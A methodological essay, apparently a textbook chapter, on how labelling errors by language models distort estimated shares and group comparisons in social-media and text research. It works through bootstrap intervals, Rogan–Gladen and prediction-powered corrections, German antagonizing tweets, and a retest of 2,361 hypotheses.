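Wass and colleagues calculated their interval with a bootstrap of 1,000 redrawn samples. Each redrawn post keeps the label GPT-3.5 gave it, even if that label is wrong. The interval therefore describes how much the share would vary if the same model labelled another 386,287 posts of the same kind.

The published interval also does not account for posts without a label. Of the 394,533 posts in the cleaned collection, 8,246 have no sentiment label, mostly because their explicit content violated OpenAI's usage policy. If none of those posts were positive, the positive share of the whole collection would be 63.9%, and if all of them were, it would be 66.0%. That range is seven times as wide as the published interval, even without accounting for labelling errors.

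The comparison between regions is more reliable than the overall figure. The model labelled 74.3% of posts from the World Health Organization's Eastern Mediterranean region as positive and 60.0% of those from its Western Pacific region. If the error rates are the same in both regions, the true gap is larger than 14 points, because label errors shrink differences. The two regions could have the same true share only if the model's false positive rate were about 0.6 in the Eastern Mediterranean region and 0.15 or 0.30 in the Western Pacific, which seems unlikely.

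Small gaps, however, could come from differences in the model's error rates alone. Europe (66.1%) and the Americas (65.4%) differ by 0.7 points, and under the second illustration a false positive rate two points higher for European posts would be enough to produce that difference.

### Precision on a balanced benchmark

Precision changes with the mix of classes, as it did in the vaccine example. In the first illustration, precision is 0.73 on the benchmark (40 of 55 positive labels were correct) but 0.95 in the full collection, where positive posts are much more common.

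For negative posts, the change goes the other way. GPT-3.5 labelled 36,505 posts (9.45%) as negative. If it finds 80% of negative posts and wrongly labels 5% of the others as negative, its precision on the balanced benchmark would be 0.89 (40 out of 45). In the collection, however, only 5.9% of posts would actually be negative, and about half of the 36,505 negative labels would be wrong.

The benchmark also could not settle whether the false positive rate was really 5%, because five errors in 100 posts are compatible with any rate from 2% to 11%. At 2%, the true negative share would be about 9.6%. At 11%, the model's mistakes alone would produce more negative labels than it actually gave, so the benchmark could not rule out a collection with no critical posts. Critical posts plainly exist, but 100 posts are too few to estimate precisely how common a rare opinion is.

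The same problem is larger in hate speech research. According to *NaijaHate* (2024), hateful content makes up 31% of standard English evaluation sets but only 0.16% of Nigerian tweets. A classifier that finds 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would have a precision of 0.88 on the evaluation sets and 0.025 on the tweets.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, compared how well publicly available hate-speech detection models perform on existing academic datasets and on random tweets. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, and three people labelled each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The models, which included two small language models from 2024, were scored by average precision, which summarises precision over every possible cut-off for flagging a post. They averaged 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

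Another reason, besides rarity, is that the models confused hateful tweets with offensive tweets that attacked no group, which were between 2.5 and 19 times as common. A test set with too few of these offensive tweets makes the false positive rate look low, so researchers cannot always carry sensitivity and specificity over from a benchmark either, even though the equation treats them as fixed.

### Rare opinions and false positives

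When very few posts belong to a class, almost every post could be a false positive. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest use a language model to label a daily sample of content and estimate what share of views goes to material that breaks the platform's rules. They show that if the true share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flagged items false. Missing real cases matters much less, because a model that misses 10% of them can lower the estimate by at most a tenth, while false positives can multiply it.

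They conclude that prompts for rare classes should aim first at a low false positive rate, and that the validation sample needs many texts from outside the class. To be 95% confident that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, a team would have to check about 3,000 such texts and find no errors. Dobi and colleagues also draw their validation texts from the same random sample as the daily estimate, because error rates from a convenience sample may not apply to what users see.

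*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) shows the inflation in real data. A small Llama 3 model, fine-tuned for the task, searched 2,977 incident logs from a British police force for signs of four kinds of vulnerability. Reviewers then checked 250 segments of the logs, and Relins and Birks used the corrections to adjust the estimated shares.

| Indicator | Share of incidents, model's labels | Share after correction (95% interval) |
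|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% (19.4–26.7%) |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% (6.3–10.3%) |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% (3.7–6.5%) |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% (2.1–4.0%) |

The rarer the indicator, the more the model overestimated its frequency, from a factor of 1.3 for mental ill health to 3.3 for homelessness. The reviewers agreed with the model on all 171 segments where it found no evidence of homelessness. The overestimate came from the 50 segments it marked as uncertain, of which the reviewers accepted seven as evidence. The model tended to flag people who were away from home, including those staying in a hotel or a hospital.

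The corrected figures may still be too high because the reviewers judged each segment against the model's label. Coders who see a model's label tend to accept it, as the experiment with vaccine quotes showed.

Narrowing the collection first can avoid the worst of the inflation. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) estimates how often police crash reports record a pregnancy, which is about one report in a thousand. At that rate, labeling without near-perfect specificity would produce more false positives than true cases. The study therefore applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only to reports already flagged by a screening step, where the share is about a thousand times higher. The screening step needs its own check, because any report it misses can't be counted.

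The privacy question in the health AI study has a similar weakness. Wass and colleagues report that 67% of the posts that mentioned privacy (45,977 of 68,943) said that health AI respects it. But GPT-3.5 also had to decide which posts were about privacy. Suppose 320,000 posts were not about privacy, and GPT-3.5 labelled 5% of them as saying AI respects privacy. Those 16,000 posts would be more than a third of the favourable ones, and without them the favourable share would fall from 67% to 57%.

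### Errors that lean one way

A model's errors often lean in one direction, so misses and false alarms don't always cancel out. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for social-desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable instead of the most accurate one. Kotte tested three small open models, each with seven billion parameters, on tweets that people had already labelled.

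The models erred in different directions on hate speech. Human coders had marked 43% of the 500 tweets as hateful. The first three columns of figures in the table come from Kotte's results, and the last shows the result of applying the same error rates to a collection in which only 5% of tweets are hateful.

| Model | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Share it reported (true share 43%) | Share it would report (true share 5%) |
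|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 0.68 | 0.24 | 43.0% | 26% |
| Mistral | 0.95 | 0.60 | 75.2% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 70.6% | 55% |

Zephyr's estimate for the first collection is exactly right, although it missed nearly a third of the hateful tweets and flagged nearly a quarter of the others. These errors cancel out when 43% of tweets are hateful, as in this collection. A researcher who checked only the total would have thought Zephyr an excellent annotator, then found five times too much hate speech in the second collection.

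All three models underestimated opposition to abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of 280 tweets as opposing it, but Zephyr labelled 27.9% that way and the other two models 43.9% each, because they moved many of these tweets to the neutral class. Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Mistral's figure rose to 53.9% when it could reason before answering, but fell to 37.1% when the prompt stressed safety and fairness. Kotte suspects that the companies' training methods cause these patterns, but the three models differ in too many ways to show this.

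Newer and larger models still have biases, but smaller ones. *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' labels with human labels on 1,698 texts about homelessness from Reddit, X, news articles and city council meetings. All six models overestimated how common "not in my backyard" opposition to housing or shelters was, by 2.4 percentage points for Grok 4, 4.0 for GPT-4.1 and 27.4 for the small Qwen 2.5 7B, and by 11.5 on average. All six also underestimated how common factual claims were, by 30.5 points on average.

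A model's bias on one label poorly predicted its bias on another. Grok 4 came closest on opposition to housing but missed the share of factual claims by 34 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed it by only one. F1 also poorly predicted bias. Qwen's F1 was about ten points lower than GPT-4.1's, yet Qwen overestimated opposition by seven times as much.

To find the cause, Karr and colleagues examined 117 texts that at least three models had wrongly labelled as opposition. A third of these texts contained a question mark, compared with a tenth of the texts that the models had correctly left out. They were also more likely to contain words about housing or homelessness. The models seem to have treated talking about housing, or asking a question about it, as a sign of opposing it. This error does not average out, because it recurs wherever people use the same words.

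### Eczema treatments on Reddit

A good kappa does not rule out this kind of error. In *Identifying Patient Sentiment in Atopic Dermatitis Treatment*, Cummins and Yu (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to label 27,272 Reddit comments about four eczema drugs as positive, neutral or negative. Two dermatologists first labelled 100 random comments without written guidelines, and Cummins and Yu tested the model on the 84 where the two agreed. The model's kappa was 0.73. Cummins and Yu called this high and gave it as their reason for using the model to label the rest.

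The model's mistakes were very one-sided:

| Dermatologists' label | Comments | GPT-4o agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26 | 24 |
| Neutral | 41 | 28 |
| Negative | 17 | 17 |

In 13 of the 15 errors, the model labeled a neutral comment as an opinion. Cummins and Yu do not report how many of these it labeled positive, but their precision and F1 scores are possible only if the number was between 3 and 13. Kappa is 0.73 at both ends of that range.

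They then reported that 29.8% of comments on dupilumab, the most discussed of the drugs, were positive, with a binomial interval of about 29.2% to 30.4%. Like the bootstrap, this interval reflects only sampling error. If the test's error rates apply to the full set, the equation gives a true share of 28% if 3 neutral comments were labelled positive and 11% if all 13 were. Both estimates are below the published interval. They are rough because they depend on only 84 comments, but those comments are also the only evidence for the published share.

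Cummins and Yu acknowledge that dropping the 16 disputed comments probably inflated the model's scores. Those comments were mostly mixed or informational, the kind on which the model would be most likely to label a neutral text as expressing an opinion.

GPT-3.5 may also have read opinions into neutral posts about health AI, which would make the 65% too high. Wass and colleagues mention that language models tend to exaggerate sentiment, but Kotte's models erred towards neutral on abortion, so the direction of the error has to be measured for each model and topic.

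### Posts and public opinion

Even with perfect labels, 65% would not measure public opinion, because the equation recovers the share of *collected posts* that a careful coder would call positive. That share differs from the share of people who favour AI in health care in several ways that no correction for labelling errors can fix.

The first is the search. Wass and colleagues looked for posts that contained both an AI term, such as "ChatGPT" or "natural language processing", and the word "health". A post complaining that a chatbot had misread a scan might contain neither. Technical search terms also favour posts by people who work with the technology.

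The collection includes posts from companies, universities, news outlets and influencers as well as private individuals. The most common topic was the technology industry, and many of the posts about it were advertising. Another common topic consisted largely of conference announcements and job openings. If 30% of all posts were promotional and all of those were positive, then even if 65% of all posts were truly positive, only half of the remaining posts would be. Past estimates put automated accounts at 9% to 15% of active users on the platform, though their share of the posts could be higher or lower.

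Post counts also don't show how many people hold a view. Removing duplicates cut the collection from 786,750 posts to 394,533, so a message that thousands of users repeated counts once, while an account that wrote 50 different messages counts 50 times. Nearly 40% of the labelled posts came from users who gave no location, which weakens the regional comparisons, and every post was in English. Pinterest's system instead weights each item by its views, which suits a platform that wants to know what its users saw but does not measure what they believe.

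Researchers can survey people directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Wass and colleagues compare their 65% with a 2023 survey of hospital patients around the world, in which 58% were positive about AI in health care. Pew Research Center asked respondents about their own care in *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023), and most answers were unfavourable. Both results can be true, since a person may welcome AI in drug research and still not want their doctor to depend on it. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a poll of 1,000 people, 63% would trust only a human to adjust their medicines, but 32% would trust only a human for dietary advice. A label of "positive toward health AI" combines all these attitudes, so a survey figure close to 65% would not show that the labels were right.

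## Political tweets in Germany: correcting estimated shares with a human-coded sample

Nobody can properly correct the 65% in the health AI study, because its hand-labelled posts were a balanced set from outside the study period. A random sample from the collection itself would have made a correction possible. For *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) hand-coded a random sample from their own collection of 17.7 million German-language tweets on trending topics, posted between spring 2021 and July 2023. They wanted to know how many of the tweets attacked opponents as enemies.

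Their codebook separates antagonization from criticism. An antagonizing tweet presents its target as an enemy or a threat, or insults or ridicules it, for example by saying that the media constantly lie to manipulate the people. A critical tweet objects to what the target does or thinks but accepts it as a legitimate opponent, for example by saying that the government made mistakes in climate policy and should rethink its strategy. All other tweets are coded "none", including those that only report someone else's attack.

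Both researchers independently coded the same 1,000 random tweets before they had a prompt to test. They disagreed on about a quarter of them (kappa 0.57), often over whether a tweet implied criticism or whether sarcasm had turned criticism into ridicule. They settled these cases by discussion. They then compared 34 open-weight models and chose Qwen3 32B, a 2025 model. Its F1 was 0.83 for "none", 0.76 for antagonization and 0.50 for criticism.

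### Subtracting the model's average error

Pournaki and Olbrich publish the model's errors separately for three groups of accounts. Adding the three tables together gives the confusion matrix for the whole sample:

| | Model: antagonizing | Model: criticism | Model: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coders: antagonizing** | 255 | 34 | 41 | 330 |
| **Coders: criticism** | 37 | 74 | 58 | 169 |
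| **Coders: none** | 53 | 18 | 430 | 501 |
| **Total** | 345 | 126 | 529 | 1,000 |

The model labelled 34.5% of these tweets antagonizing and the coders 33.0%, so the model's share is 1.5 points too high. In the full collection it labelled 34.2% antagonizing. Prediction-powered inference, the correction applied earlier to the simulated protest documents, removes this error:

corrected share = model's share of all texts − (model's share of the sample − coders' share of the sample)

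The corrected share for antagonization is 34.2 − (34.5 − 33.0) = 32.7%. For criticism, the model's share in the sample is lower than the human coders' share, so the correction raises the estimate to 16.8 − (12.6 − 16.9) = 21.1%.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 1,000 coded tweets. Each tweet has an error of +1 if the model wrongly put it in the class, −1 if the model missed it and 0 otherwise. For antagonization there were 90 false alarms and 75 misses, so the errors have a variance of 0.165, and

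margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / 1,000 + variance of the model's labels / 17.7 million)

The second term is negligible, and the margin is 2.5 points, which gives an interval from 30.2% to 35.3%. Pournaki and Olbrich point out that a bootstrap like the one in the health AI study would have given a margin of about 0.02 points.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and extended it to medians and regression coefficients, which matter for the 2,361 retested hypotheses. For a simple share, the method is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. It needs no assumption about how accurate the model is, as long as the coded sample is random.

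### What 17.7 million labels add

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, advise researchers to publish the estimate from the human labels alone beside the corrected one. The German tables contain the data needed for that comparison. The human margins below are new calculations, not figures from the paper.

| | Model, all tweets | Coders, 1,000 tweets | Corrected |
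|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonizing | 34.2% | 33.0% ± 2.9 | 32.7% ± 2.5 |
| Criticism | 16.8% | 16.9% ± 2.3 | 21.1% ± 2.4 |
| None | 49.0% | 50.1% ± 3.1 | 46.2% ± 2.5 |

The 17.7 million model labels narrow the margin of error for antagonization from 2.9 to 2.5 points, the same gain as hand-coding about 340 more tweets. They are more useful for splitting the collection by month, issue or target, where a sample of 1,000 tweets leaves few in each group.

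Adding the model's labels made the estimate for criticism slightly less precise than using the coders' labels alone. According to Song and colleagues, the correction makes an estimate more precise only if the variance of the model's labels is less than twice their covariance with the human labels. For criticism, the variance is 0.110 and twice the covariance is 0.105, because the model agrees with the coders too rarely on this class.

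A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by using the model's labels only as far as they help:

estimate = coders' share of the sample + λ × (model's share of all texts − model's share of the sample)

Pournaki and Olbrich set λ to 1, which gives the ordinary correction; setting it to 0 would ignore the model. The variance is lowest when λ is about 0.62 for antagonization, which gives an estimated share of 32.8% ± 2.3, and 0.48 for criticism, which gives 18.9% ± 2.1.

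The antagonization estimate barely depends on the method, but the criticism estimate is 16.9%, 18.9% or 21.1%, depending on how much weight the model's labels get.

### A gap between the sample and the collection

These three figures differ because the model labelled 12.6% of the coded tweets as criticism but 16.8% of the full collection. If the coded tweets are a random draw and the model worked the same way on both, this gap is about 3.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least this large in fewer than 1 in 2,000 samples.

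The gap between the coded sample and the full collection comes from left- and right-leaning accounts. The model found criticism in 12.7% of the coded tweets from left-leaning accounts but 19.8% of all their tweets. For right-leaning accounts, the figures are 13.4% and 18.3%. For accounts in neither camp, they are 11.5% and 10.8%, a difference that chance easily explains. Left-leaning, right-leaning and unassigned accounts make up 38%, 34% and 28% of the sample, and the published percentages imply nearly the same mix for the collection, so an uneven mix of camps does not explain the gap.

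The human-coded sample may not be a random draw from exactly the tweets the model labelled. The team collected 19.1 million tweets and analysed 17.7 million, so a sample drawn before the final selection could differ from the tweets analysed.

The model's set-up may also have changed between the comparison of models and the labelling of the full collection. Pournaki and Olbrich ran the comparison with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and labelled the full collection with vLLM, which is faster. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) notes that Ollama loads its own converted copy of a model's weights. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that switching between such programs often changes more individual answers than the difference in overall accuracy suggests. Set-up may have affected the comparison too. GPT-OSS-20B came last with a macro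 F1 of 0.13, below a model with 270 million parameters, which looks more like a technical fault than a failure to understand German tweets.

The right estimate depends on the cause, which none of this establishes. If the cause was chance, the coded sample happened to contain too little criticism, and adjusting upwards is correct. If the set-up changed, the correction applies one annotator's errors to another, and the coders' 16.9% is the safer figure. If the sample was not random, neither figure is reliable. Running the final set-up once more on the 1,000 coded tweets would take minutes and show whether the set-up was responsible.

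Antagonization does not have this problem, since the model's shares were 34.5% and 34.2%. The main finding, that about a third of these tweets were antagonizing, holds with or without the model.

### A separate correction for each camp

Pournaki and Olbrich sorted accounts into camps by who retweeted whom, and corrected each camp using only its own coded tweets:

| Accounts | Coded tweets | Antagonizing: model → corrected | Criticism: model → corrected |
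|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 377 | 28.9% → 28.4% | 19.8% → 23.8% |
| Right-leaning | 344 | 46.2% → 48.8% | 18.3% → 18.9% |
| Unassigned | 279 | 26.8% → 18.9% | 10.8% → 20.1% |

The overall correction for antagonization is 1.5 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The model missed some antagonization on the right and found far too much among unassigned accounts, where the corrections reach 7.9 points for antagonization and 9.3 for criticism. Subtracting 1.5 points from every group's estimate would have left antagonization among unassigned accounts at 25.3%, six points above the corrected figure for that group.

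Correcting each camp separately gives wide margins of error, at four to five points per camp. Right-leaning tweets were still clearly more often antagonizing than left-leaning ones, by 20.4 points with a margin of about 6. The gap was 17.3 points in the model's uncorrected labels. The 3.1-point difference between the two camps' corrections is well within its margin of error, so it does not establish that the model treats the camps differently. The unassigned accounts do differ from the right-leaning ones, by 10.5 points with a margin of 6.4.

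These intervals do not account for errors in assigning accounts to camps. Such errors would usually make the camps look more alike, so they are unlikely to have caused the difference.

### Dividing by the model's ability to tell classes apart

The Rogan–Gladen correction, introduced with the posts about health AI, uses the model's sensitivity and false positive rate instead of its average error. It comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and machine-learning researchers call the same formula "adjusted count" or "adjusted classify and count". *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) calls it arguably the simplest way to correct a count of labels when the mix of classes has changed.

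The formula divides by sensitivity minus the false positive rate, called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one that guesses. In the health agency example, J is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The next table applies both corrections to that example, using the 1,000 coded posts to correct the labels on all 100,000. In the second column, the model flags 16% of the collection, the same share as in the sample. In the third, it flags 17%, a difference that often arises by chance.

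| Method | Model flags 16% of all posts | Model flags 17% of all posts | 95% margin, in points (at 16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 16% | 17% | ±0.2 |
| Coded sample alone | 10% | 10% | ±1.9 |
| Prediction-powered | 10% | 11% | ±2.1 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned (λ = 0.40) | 10% | 10.4% | ±1.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% | 11.7% | ±3.3 |

All the corrections recover the true 10% share when the sample matches the collection. When the two differ by one percentage point, Rogan–Gladen enlarges the difference because it divides by 0.60, while the tuned estimate keeps only two-fifths of it.

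Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a larger variance in large samples than the ordinary prediction-powered estimate, unless the model makes no errors. They also compared the methods on real data in which people and an AI judge had each picked the better of two chatbots' answers. With 40 to 50 human verdicts per comparison, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for tuned prediction-powered inference, 35 to 44 for the ordinary version and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

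The corrected share can be uninformative in practice too. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) used adjusted count to estimate how often chatbots agree with authoritarian statements, with a bootstrap that also resampled the human-labelled answers. For one model, EuroLLM 9B, the corrected share was 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%.

For the German tweets, J is 0.64 for antagonization and 0.38 for criticism. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is 32.5% ± 3.6 for antagonization, which agrees with the other estimates, and 28% ± 6.4 for criticism, far above the coders' 16.9%. For criticism, dividing by J widens the unexplained 4-point gap to 11 points.

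### Carrying a correction over to other texts

So far, the human-coded texts have come from the collection under study. Researchers also want to reuse a correction on next month's posts or on another platform, which requires different assumptions for each of the two methods.

Suppose opposition to the vaccine doubles to 20% and the agency codes no new posts. With the same error rates, the model flags 22%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the earlier 6-point correction and gives 16%, but Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favour Rogan–Gladen for this reason. The Rogan–Gladen correction can be applied to a collection with a different mix of classes, provided the model's error rates depend only on a text's true class.

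Suppose instead that opposition stays at 10% but the new posts are more sarcastic, and the model's false positive rate rises from 10% to 15%. The model then flags 20.5% of posts. Prediction-powered inference gives an estimate of 14.5%, and Rogan–Gladen gives 17.5% because it also divides the new error by 0.60.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one group's error rates for another can reverse the result of a comparison. AI judges graded the exam answers of two smaller models, and in biology one judge's J was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. When Fiedler used the error rates from one model's answers for both, one biology comparison came out clearly negative although the true difference was positive. He recommends estimating J for each group before comparing them. The problem is milder for the German camps. Applying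 the error rates from all 1,000 tweets to each camp would put the gap between right and left at 27 points, because the model's false positive rate was 16% for right-leaning accounts and 11% for left-leaning ones.

Pournaki and Olbrich find that antagonization rose over time. Their human-coded sample has fewer than 40 tweets per month, so they subtract the same 1.5 percentage points from the model's estimate for every month. The corrected share rose from 28.4% between October 2021 and July 2022 to 37.2% in the same months a year later. Because both figures have the same correction, this rise of 8.8 points equals the rise in the model's uncorrected share.

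Subtracting a constant assumes that the model's average error stayed the same, while Rogan–Gladen assumes that its sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same. For an imperfect model, these assumptions cannot both hold if the true share changed. Under the Rogan–Gladen assumption, the rise was about 14 points. For the model's errors to have produced the whole rise, its false positive rate would have had to roughly double, from 13% to 26%, which seems unlikely. A smaller increase in that rate could still account for part of the rise. Each period should contain several hundred coded tweets, enough to correct the periods separately.

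The comparison with ordinary Twitter traffic is weaker. Pournaki and Olbrich labelled 2.2 million German tweets from a 1% random sample of the platform and estimated that 18.2% were antagonizing and 12.0% critical, against 32.5% and 20.2% for trending topics in the same months. Human coders did not label any tweets from the random sample. If its estimates received the same corrections as those for trending tweets, more than a third of the 12.0% comes from the correction. With the Rogan–Gladen formula, the antagonizing share would be about 10%. Trending topics are estimated to be more antagonizing either way, but "almost twice" could be closer to three times. Human coding of 200 tweets from the random sample would make this ratio more certain.

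The same doubt applies to individual issues. The study estimates that antagonization appears in roughly 15% of tweets about gaming and roughly 15% of holiday greetings. A false positive rate of 13% would produce almost that share even if none of the tweets contained antagonization.

### Which texts people should code

A random sample is the simplest design, but posts can also be sampled with unequal chances if the researcher knows those chances. The agency could have people code 500 of the 16,000 posts that the model flagged and 500 of the 84,000 that it did not. About 219 of the first group and 18 of the second would oppose the vaccine. Pooling the two groups without weights gives 24% opposition, and the ordinary prediction-powered formula applied to this sample gives minus 10%. Weighting each group by its share of all posts gives 0.16 × 0.44 + 0.84 × 0.036 = 10%, with a margin of error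 of 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample.

Dobi and colleagues use this principle at Pinterest. An item's chance of entering the daily sample rises with its views and with a risk score from the platform's safety models, and the estimate weights each item by the inverse of that chance. The risk score affects which items are sampled but not how they are labeled, so if the safety models get worse, the interval widens but the estimate does not become biased.

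Weighting fails when a text's chance of being hand-coded depends on its true label in a way the researcher doesn't know. Song and colleagues tested this with house prices, making expensive houses more likely to be in the labelled sample. Every method they tried was biased, including the one that used only the labelled houses. A team that codes the tweets that caught its attention has the same problem.

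*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, a 2026 paper, presents a method that chooses which texts humans should check as labeling proceeds. Its confidence intervals remain valid however often the researcher looks at the results before deciding to stop. To estimate the share of misinformation among news headlines with an interval 10 percentage points wide, the method needed 616 human labels, against 742 for the best competing method. Being able to stop at any point requires extra labels. A researcher who fixes the sample size in advance can get an equally narrow interval by having people label about 380 randomly chosen headlines, without using a model.

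### One sample for three jobs

Pournaki and Olbrich used the same 1,000 tweets to refine the prompt, choose among the 34 models and correct the final shares. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the annotator is independent of the coded texts. As with the vaccination tweets reused as prompt examples, the model may do better on these 1,000 tweets than on the rest, which would make the correction too small.

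Song and colleagues use the term "double-dipping" for tuning a model on the same labelled sample that is then used to correct its estimates. In an extreme test, they trained a model on the 1,000 labelled houses they later used for the correction, plus 1,000 others. For most of the quantities they estimated, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only about half the time. The damage here is probably much smaller, because a prompt cannot memorize 1,000 tweets as a trained model can. Double-dipping also doesn't explain the gap in criticism, because tuning should have pulled the model's share of the sample towards the coders' 16.9%, and it was 12.6%.

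Using 300 of the tweets to develop prompts and choose a model, and the other 700 for the correction, would have removed the doubt but widened the margin of error for antagonization from 2.5 to 3.0 points.

All the corrections also treat the coders' final labels as correct. The two researchers initially disagreed on about 250 tweets. If they had settled 30 of those as antagonizing instead of critical, the corrected share of antagonization would have been three points higher, which is more than the published margin. A second pair of coders using the same codebook could easily have differed by that much, and the formula for the margin does not account for such differences.

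## 2,361 hypotheses retested: how labelling errors change research findings

Many studies label texts to compare groups, for example to test whether one party's tweets attack opponents more often than another's. Labelling errors that hardly change the overall share of attacking tweets can still change the result of that comparison. To find out how often this happens, Baumann and colleagues reran comparisons on 37 annotation tasks from 21 social-science datasets, first with human labels and then with language-model labels. They call a wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings "LLM hacking". The term echoes p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, but it also covers honest mistakes, where a researcher made a reasonable choice and was unlucky.

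### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). Baumann and colleagues compare the conclusions drawn from the model's labels and from human labels, and distinguish four errors. A false positive (Type I) is a significant difference that appears only with the model's labels, and a false negative (Type II) is one that appears only with the human labels. A wrong sign (Type S) is a significant difference in the opposite direction. A wrong size (Type M) is a difference in the right direction but of the wrong magnitude. They describe this as an exaggerated effect, but their measure also counts understated ones.

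In the health agency example, regions A and B each have 1,000 posts. The model finds 70% of the opposed posts in both regions, but its specificity can vary.

| Error | True share opposed, A and B | Specificity, A and B | Model's shares, A and B | Conclusion from the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 10%, 10% | 0.90, 0.95 | 16%, 11.5% | A is more opposed (p = 0.003) |
| False negative | 14%, 10% | 0.90, 0.90 | 18.4%, 16% | No significant difference (p = 0.16) |
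| Wrong sign | 14%, 10% | 0.95, 0.88 | 14.1%, 17.8% | B is more opposed (p = 0.02) |
| Wrong size | 20%, 10% | 0.90, 0.90 | 22%, 16% | A is more opposed, by 6 points instead of 10 |

When the model has the same error rates in both regions, the estimated difference is 60% of the true one. Such errors can hide a difference but, on average, can't create or reverse one unless the error rates differ between the groups. A larger sample makes a false difference look more certain. With 50,000 posts from each region, the false difference in the first row would be about 21 standard errors from zero, and nothing in the regression output would look wrong.

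### What the retest found

For each of the 2,361 hypotheses, Baumann and colleagues split the texts into two groups and tested whether a label was more common in one of them. They based 48% of the splits on information that came with the dataset, such as the author's gender, and the rest on keywords, such as whether a tweet mentions "Trump". Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels and 1.4 million regressions.

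The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. The error rates below are therefore out of date for current models.

| Labels from | False positives | False negatives | Wrong sign | Combined risk | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% | 40.5% |
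| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% | 77.1% |
| Random guessing | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% | – |

The false-positive column covers only hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover only those for which the human labels showed one. The combined risk is half the sum of the three, averaged over tasks. The headline rates of wrong conclusions, about 31% for the best models and about half for the smallest, are therefore the shares of hypotheses that would be wrong if half of all hypotheses had a real difference behind them, rather than simple counts.

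Random guessing has a low false positive rate because random errors seldom differ systematically between the groups being compared. GPT-4o's rate is more than three times as high, which suggests that many of its errors differed between the groups.

More accurate models had a lower risk of wrong conclusions on average, but a high score did not rule them out. In one task with 489 essays, some combinations of model and prompt had a weighted F1 of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses. Weighted F1 can hide poor performance on a rare class, which may partly explain this. The risk was also unrelated to agreement among the human coders.

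The alternative annotator test was somewhat better at warning of wrong conclusions, but Baumann and colleagues could compare it with the risk of a wrong conclusion on only five tasks. On four of them, models that matched individual coders better tended to have a lower risk, though passing the test did not guarantee a correct conclusion.

### Choosing labels that give the desired result

A researcher who wants a particular result can try different models and prompts and report only the combination that produces it. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination produced a false positive. Among the hypotheses with a significant difference, at least one combination hid the difference for 98.1% and at least one reversed it for 68.3%.

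These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations. If these were independent and each had only the usual 5% false positive rate, at least one would give a false positive 99% of the time. The figures show how easily a dishonest researcher could succeed, but they don't measure how unreliable the labels are.

With only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no difference. If the 35 combinations had been independent, each with GPT-4o's false positive rate, they would have produced one for almost every such hypothesis. The models must therefore be making many of the same mistakes on the same hypotheses. Reporting the results from all the combinations, as Baumann and colleagues recommend, would expose a cherry-picked result but not a mistake that most of the models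 share.

They also ran a regression to find what predicts a wrong conclusion. Together, the predictors explained 15% of the variance, and the table breaks down that 15%.

| Predictor | Share of the explained variance |
|---|---|
| Whether the human labels showed a significant difference | 56.6% |
| The annotation task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| Weighted F1 | 7.7% |
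| The model | 2.5% |
| Examples in the prompt, and its level of detail | about 0.1% |

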